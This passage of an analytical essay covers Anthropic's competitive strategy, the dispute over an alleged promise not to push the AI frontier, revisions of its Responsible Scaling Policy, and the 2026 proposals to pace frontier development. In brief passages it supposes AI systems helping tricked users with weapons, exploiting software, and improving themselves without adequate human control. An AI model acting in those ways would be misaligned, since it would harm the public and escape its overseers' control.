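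They considered OpenAI's system card a less successful signal. Researchers had liked it, but ChatGPT's release four months earlier had made rival companies feel they had to hurry. The paper gave Google's green lane as an example. They wrote that the result was strikingly similar to the race to the bottom that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid.

The delay of Claude is fairly good evidence that Anthropic was sincere, since a company that cared only about revenue would have had less reason to wait. But the strength of that evidence depends on how much Anthropic expected to lose by waiting. Few people knew in mid-2022 how popular chatbots would become, so Anthropic may have expected to lose much less than it did. The delay was also a poor way to reassure competitors, because Anthropic explained it publicly only when it was starting to deploy Claude.

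The New York Times reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met Toner a few weeks before the board fired him in November and complained that the paper seemed to criticise OpenAI's work on safety while praising its biggest rival. He told colleagues in an email that he had reprimanded her and that the paper was dangerous to the company. According to Futurism's summary of the report, he was concerned partly because the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI at the time. The New Yorker later reported, citing a source familiar with the events, that Altman had played board members off against one another to force Toner out, an account relayed in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*.

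The board fired Altman on 17 November, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Large numbers of staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. Toner resigned. Of the four board members who had removed Altman, only Adam D'Angelo stayed.

A disagreement about hype was at most one of the reasons the board fired Altman. The programmer Simon Willison (2023), who linked to press coverage of the dispute, noted that the board had been fighting for more than a year, including over who should replace members who had left. In May 2024 Toner accused Altman of repeated dishonesty (Fortune 2024) and said the board had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

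If Toner's account is right, OpenAI's board, which was legally responsible for the company's mission, had no chance to consider the launch that started the race. Karnofsky had advised companies to set up a process to judge whether a harmless product might still add to hype. OpenAI had the non-profit control he had cited as an example of better governance, but that control is of little use if nobody tells the board about the decision. OpenAI may simply not have foreseen that a preview of an existing kind of model needed discussing.

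### Claude 3 and the alleged promise

Anthropic released Claude 3, a family of three models, on 4 March 2024. It said that the models set "new industry benchmarks" and that Opus, the most capable of the three, did better than its peers on most of the common tests. It also said it believed that being at the frontier was the most effective way to steer AI towards good outcomes.

Claude 3 surprised many people in AI safety, because they thought Anthropic had promised not to push the frontier forward. People in the field disagreed about whether Anthropic had made such a promise and whether Claude 3 broke it.

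The test results suggest only a modest advance. Anthropic compared Opus mostly with the original GPT-4, which was almost a year old. It acknowledged in a footnote that engineers had reported higher scores for the newer GPT-4 Turbo. Readers who collected the scores found that GPT-4 Turbo did better on every test that had results for both models. On an independent set of 267 Connections word puzzles, GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0 and Opus 27.3. But Opus did unusually well on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer by searching the web. It got about 50 per cent right, compared with 65 to 75 per cent for people with doctorates in the relevant field. Some users also found it better than GPT-4 at programming and mathematics, despite the test scores.

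The evidence of a promise came mostly from private conversations. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who was Open Philanthropy's main funder and an early investor in Anthropic, said Amodei had given him the impression of a commitment "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen then described a conversation with Amodei in late October 2022. Gwern came away with the impression that Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but release only second-best ones and wait for another company to release something better before catching up. A critic of Anthropic later wrote that Nishad Singh, a former executive at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and another early investor, had the same impression as Moskovitz.

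These accounts support one another, though Gwern gave his only after Moskovitz's was public, and Singh's was second-hand. They also fit Anthropic's behaviour. Its first two generations of Claude came out after ChatGPT, and Claude 2 was clearly weaker than GPT-4. In 2023 another person reported hearing from an employee that Anthropic wanted to stay near the front of the field but not lead it, to avoid making the race worse.

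Nobody produced a written promise by Anthropic never to release the best model. *Core views* had committed the company to caution about demonstrations and publication, but did not promise this. Even some of Anthropic's critics said they knew of no public statement that ruled out such a release. They argued, though, that Amodei's remarks had strongly implied the company would not do it, and that this impression had helped Anthropic recruit people who did not want to work for a company that was racing.

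In a leaked pitch to investors, however, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone else to catch up. Some critics concluded that Amodei must have misled either these investors or people like Moskovitz. Gwern disagreed, arguing that a company could build a commanding lead without releasing its best model. If a new competitor appeared, the company could release the improvements it had held back or cut its prices. A critic replied that investors were unlikely to give billions of dollars to a company that had promised never to sell a substantially better product than its main rival.

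Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said he had never had the impression that the company would avoid advancing the state of the art. Before he joined, he understood that it would think carefully about when to release models and would advance capabilities for the sake of safety research. He saw these as general thoughts about strategy, and suggested that an honest miscommunication had grown as people repeated it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said he had talked to more people about it and would bet against that explanation.

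Other employees said that holding back might have been Anthropic's practical priority a couple of years earlier, but had never been an explicit policy. After Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, one person said they had asked the company directly and been told that it had no policy against releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art, and that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond it. If this report is accurate, Anthropic itself did not defend Claude 3 as only catching up with GPT-4.

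Habryka returned to the subject in 2026, commenting on a post by Karnofsky about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they grow more capable. Habryka said he had raised the supposed promise with many employees, who often disputed that Anthropic had broken one. In almost every conversation, he said, they contrasted any vague promises about capabilities with the scaling policy, which they described as an explicit commitment. Some staff and supporters had similarly argued in 2024 that the policy, published in September 2023, limited how fast Anthropic could go without adequate safeguards and did not require it to stay behind its competitors. A critic replied that readers who already believed in the earlier promise would not have recognised this as a change.

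Most likely, Amodei described a real intention in 2022, some listeners understood it as a commitment, and Anthropic changed its strategy after ChatGPT without clearly announcing it. In that case no one would have to have lied, but it would still be a serious failure of communication, since investors and prospective employees were basing decisions partly on what they thought the company would do.

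The release put pressure on OpenAI to respond with a stronger model, which may have made the race worse. One defender of Anthropic argued that a strong competitor could also slow OpenAI down, because investors who might have given all their money to a clear leader would divide it among several similar companies and expect lower profits from each. This argument works best if total investment stays roughly the same, but Karnofsky worried that exciting new products would increase it.

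## Karnofsky at Anthropic and the race in 2025 and 2026

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, almost two years after advising AI companies to avoid unnecessary acceleration. He reported to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, and advised the company on how to prepare for the risks of advanced AI. Anthropic was competing to build the best models, and Karnofsky thought it was right to.

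He gave his reasons to Rob Wiblin in July 2025 in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a podcast interview from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. Karnofsky said he was not exactly a neutral party because he was married to Anthropic's president, and that this had influenced his decision to work there. Non-profits can offer neutrality, but he thought nobody would see him as neutral wherever he worked.

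### Whether a careful company would slow the race by leaving

By 2025, Karnofsky thought the prisoner's dilemma explained almost nothing about AI risk. Many people who worry about AI see the race as this kind of dilemma, in which every company would like to slow down but fears losing to the others. Karnofsky himself had given an example of two companies in this position in 2022.

Karnofsky objected that many of the players do not want to slow down. Some do not believe in the risks. Others, he suspected, might accept a 10 per cent chance of destroying the world for a 10 per cent chance of building the most successful business in history. If Anthropic dropped out, these companies would be delighted, because they would have a better chance of winning and would find it easier to hire people who wanted to work at the frontier.

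Karnofsky then imagined that everyone who shared his views stayed away from AI companies. He expected only a slight slowdown, mostly because fewer people would work on making AI more capable. The remaining companies would take the investment and much of the talent. He would welcome the slowdown, but he thought the world would be worse off overall, because a competitive company can reduce risk in ways that outsiders cannot. It can develop safety measures cheap enough for rivals to copy, attract staff who care about safety so that rivals have to compete for them, and tell the world how the most powerful models behave.

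Karnofsky still wanted AI to move more slowly. He said that if everyone thought as he did, the world would probably pause development and demand a very strong safety case before continuing. He had said in 2023 that careful companies needed to succeed. He had once been unsure that a company could compete at the frontier and still put safety first, but he now thought Anthropic was doing both, though he warned that this might not last. He also said openly that Anthropic should care a lot about winning.

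Anthropic's publicity could speed up its rivals even if its departure would not slow them down. A company determined to win will ignore a competitor's departure, but it may still copy an ability the competitor demonstrates, or raise money from investors excited by the demonstration. The eager racers Karnofsky described are the same incautious actors he had feared would race harder after impressive news. Someone could therefore accept everything he told Wiblin and still follow his advice about hype.

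He also told Wiblin that slowdowns used to be worth less, because people did little with the extra time. He was discussing what would have happened if safety-minded people had stayed away from AI "10 or 20 years ago", not retracting his 2023 advice. He did not say when extra time became more valuable.

Karnofsky's evidence about other companies came largely from private conversations. When Wiblin suggested that their leaders might secretly wish they could slow down, Karnofsky replied that he knew a fair amount about what the big players said in different settings, and that he would be very surprised if this were true of Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or the people building AI in China. He admitted that he would be embarrassed if everyone turned out to be thinking it.

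### The Responsible Scaling Policy from 2023 to 2026

Much of Karnofsky's work at Anthropic was on its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). He had developed the idea of such policies in 2023 with Christiano and METR, a non-profit that grew out of the testing project Christiano had helped to start. Under such a policy, as with the standards on Karnofsky's February list, a company would name dangerous abilities in advance and delay development or deployment if the matching safeguards were not ready. For example, a model that could help an ordinary person make a biological weapon would need strong protection against users who try to trick it into helping.

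Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. That version grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and left the higher levels largely undefined. In October 2024, Anthropic made the tests more flexible but kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. In May 2025, it put the third level, ASL-3, into effect for the first time. That month it also narrowed the level's security requirements, so that safeguards no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.

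The biggest change came on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says that Anthropic cannot commit to following the industry recommendations alone. Its reason is that the overall risk depends on many developers. If one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the paused developer would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. In place of the old commitment, Anthropic promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models.

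Anthropic's announcement (2026) also described what had gone wrong. The company had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this was not strong evidence that the danger was high. Governments had acted slowly. Some safeguards might also be impossible for one company to put in place alone. For example, the research organisation RAND had said that security good enough to stop the most capable states from stealing a model was not currently possible.

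Karnofsky, who worked on the new version, defended it on the day it came out. He said he had never meant these policies to make one company pause while others went ahead. METR's original proposal had included an escape clause for that situation, provided the company was open about the danger. He wanted the policies to make companies work harder on safety and to give governments something to build on. He believed the first aim had partly succeeded, because the policy had got busy teams across Anthropic to cooperate and so made its models harder to misuse than they would otherwise have been.

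But he thought the higher levels were distorting the company's work. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant abilities within two years, and he saw no way to have the safeguards ready by then without a pause that might last years. Staff therefore had a reason to argue that a model had not crossed a threshold. He preferred goals that were ambitious but achievable. He also expected that if Anthropic paused alone in the political climate of early 2026, it would look deluded and help its rivals raise money and recruit. He thought pausing alone could be right in some circumstances, but did not think anyone could define them well enough in advance to commit to it. This is close to his 2023 view that companies' commitments should generally be non-binding.

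Critics objected mainly to how Anthropic had presented the earlier policy. Employees had described it to Habryka as an explicit commitment. Others argued that a policy is not a commitment if the company can rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient. They also said that people had chosen careers partly because of the policy. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in the complaint about careers, but he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom.

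METR's escape clause supports Karnofsky's account of what he intended, but Anthropic's own text better supports the critics. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy describes the previous version as a commitment to keep risk at acceptable levels "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", so the people who took the earlier policy as a promise to act alone had read it correctly.

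Another critic questioned Karnofsky's division between cautious and incautious developers. The critic argued that a company is cautious because of what it does, so one that speeds up to match a careless rival is no longer cautious. Karnofsky could reply that the company may still take more precautions than its rival at the same speed. But the objection is serious for anyone who defends racing by arguing that the careful company should be in front.

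An appendix to the policy sets out how Anthropic will respond to competitors. In the appendix, a "highly capable" model is roughly one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic will do | Will it delay its own AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will very soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
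| All competitors with such models can make strong arguments for their safety | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has done so |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The appendix contains no promise for the case in which a careless competitor is close behind. Karnofsky considered this case the most realistic, since he thought some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity.

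### Publicity without release

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said was exceptionally good at hacking. It gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. The research group Epoch AI concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model was a real advance in exploiting such weaknesses, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

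Anthropic limited misuse and gave defenders time by holding the model back, but by announcing it, the company still showed competitors that the ability was within reach, a risk Karnofsky had warned about in his minefield essay. Calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises it. However, Anthropic could hardly have kept the ability secret, since the organisations repairing their software had to know why the work was urgent. Karnofsky had also wanted developers to demonstrate dangers.

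Anthropic was more secretive about how fast it was improving its models. It let METR examine internal data and interview staff. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the research, as ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. But in METR's published report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers.

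Karnofsky recommended this kind of selective sharing, but it leaves outsiders unable to check the estimate. METR thought that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, so readers have some reason not to rely on the company's word alone. Letting an independent group see the evidence and publish only its conclusions is a reasonable compromise if people trust the group.

### Investment in 2023 and 2026

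Karnofsky argued in 2023 that investment in AI could still grow a lot. Stanford University's *AI Index Report* (2024) put worldwide private investment in generative AI at about $25 billion for 2023. Anthropic raised $450 million in a funding round in May 2023. Its initial public offering in November 2026, which ABC News called the largest on record, raised $81 billion. That was 180 times as much as the May 2023 round and more than three times worldwide private investment in generative AI in 2023.

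Share offerings differ from private funding rounds, so the second comparison shows only the scale of the change. It doesn't show how much of the money hype attracted. By 2026 AI products were earning large revenues, and many investors would have wanted a stake in these businesses even without flashy demonstrations. But companies still had reasons to excite investors. The writer Dave Karpf pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was promoting a potential market of $30 trillion as it prepared to sell its shares. In the same weeks, its chief executive was calling for AI to slow down.

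### The turn to pacing

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. Pacing means limiting the speed of frontier AI development by law or by agreement between companies.

Dario Amodei took up the idea in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer and that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same sort of access that employees have, that democratic governments work with the industry to control the pace, and that the United States seek agreement with China on safety while restricting China's access to advanced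 chips.

Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Karnofsky had said he would be surprised to learn that certain people, including Musk, secretly wished for a slowdown. Praising an essay is easy, and Musk may have changed his mind since 2025, when AI was much weaker. Still, the response is some evidence that more of the race was a coordination problem than Karnofsky had thought, or that it had become one. Karpf's concern was instead that the industry, and particularly the company then winning the race, should not decide how to regulate itself.

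On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside companies. It would also set speed limits to stop AI from improving itself without adequate human control, and let the government block companies from training models whose safeguards had not kept up. One proposed limit is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next. Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day wait, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026).

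Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He said the company wanted better security and alignment first, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from frontier development to safety projects. The delay did not affect the models Anthropic was already selling.

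*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up almost half of it. The company's shares nevertheless rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. One day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that a short delay frightened investors. Nine months earlier, Karnofsky had expected that a company that paused alone would help its rivals raise money, though he was thinking of a longer pause and of the political climate at the time. He had also written that the leader in a race is often the most credible person to offer a draw.

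On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight each time, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity. For a text of *n* words to which the model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

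OpenAI also published its own models' figures. Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic researcher, called this a true olive branch in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), explaining that such figures are among the most closely guarded information at frontier companies and that OpenAI had no assurance that anyone else would reciprocate.

Anthropic did so on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity was a poor basis for limits because it misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving rewards. A company could then make a model much better at hacking or research without making it much better at predicting text.

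### Whether Anthropic sped up the race

Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 and left about three months before publishing the letter in late November 2026. Zarkesh believed the company's founders and staff were sincere, and gave it a great deal of credit for the delayed training run, but also thought Anthropic had significantly accelerated the race. It had pushed the frontier forward itself, and its success had pressured OpenAI and Google to concentrate on AI that improves itself. It had also helped Chinese developers, who could train their models on Claude's outputs, a method called distillation.

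The letter describes how this happened to a company that had worried about acceleration from the start. Employees who believe Anthropic is more careful than its rivals have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, so they accept compromises more easily. They also have a reason to think badly of those rivals, because their own racing is harder to justify if the rivals are trustworthy. According to Zarkesh, the company first doubted whether to do capabilities research at all, then tried to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and finally came to see pushing towards self-improving AI as desirable. Zarkesh arrived after the dispute over Claude 3, so the account of the early years may be second-hand.

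If Zarkesh is right about the incentive, Karnofsky's case is weaker too. His defence of competing depends on the claim that many rivals would never slow down, which people at Anthropic have a strong motive to believe. The claim may still be true, but outsiders should want more evidence for it than his impression of private conversations.

Amodei's defence is what he calls a "race to the top", in which a successful and responsible company makes others compete on safety. He says that when recruits join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. There is better evidence that Anthropic's policies spread. Anthropic noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first scaling policy. California, New York and the European Union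 later began to require companies to publish safety frameworks.

But this evidence concerns only one side of the account. Amodei writes that the race to the top works better for the leading company, but he concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, because the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who discussed Amodei's reply to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), considers that record mixed. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that Anthropic leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He thinks this is a bad bargain if even the best company's safety is inadequate. He also points to Amodei's admission that a company in second place can still influence others, though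 less powerfully.

In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous CA23 (2026) thinks Anthropic is really trying to carry out the plan that Scott Alexander had sketched on OpenAI's behalf, which was to build up a lead and use it for safety work later. But CA23 doubts that Anthropic will have even a month's lead to use. Anthropic announced its six-week delay the day after CA23 published this. If CA23's estimate also holds for the present race, the delay is long enough for a rival to overtake Anthropic.
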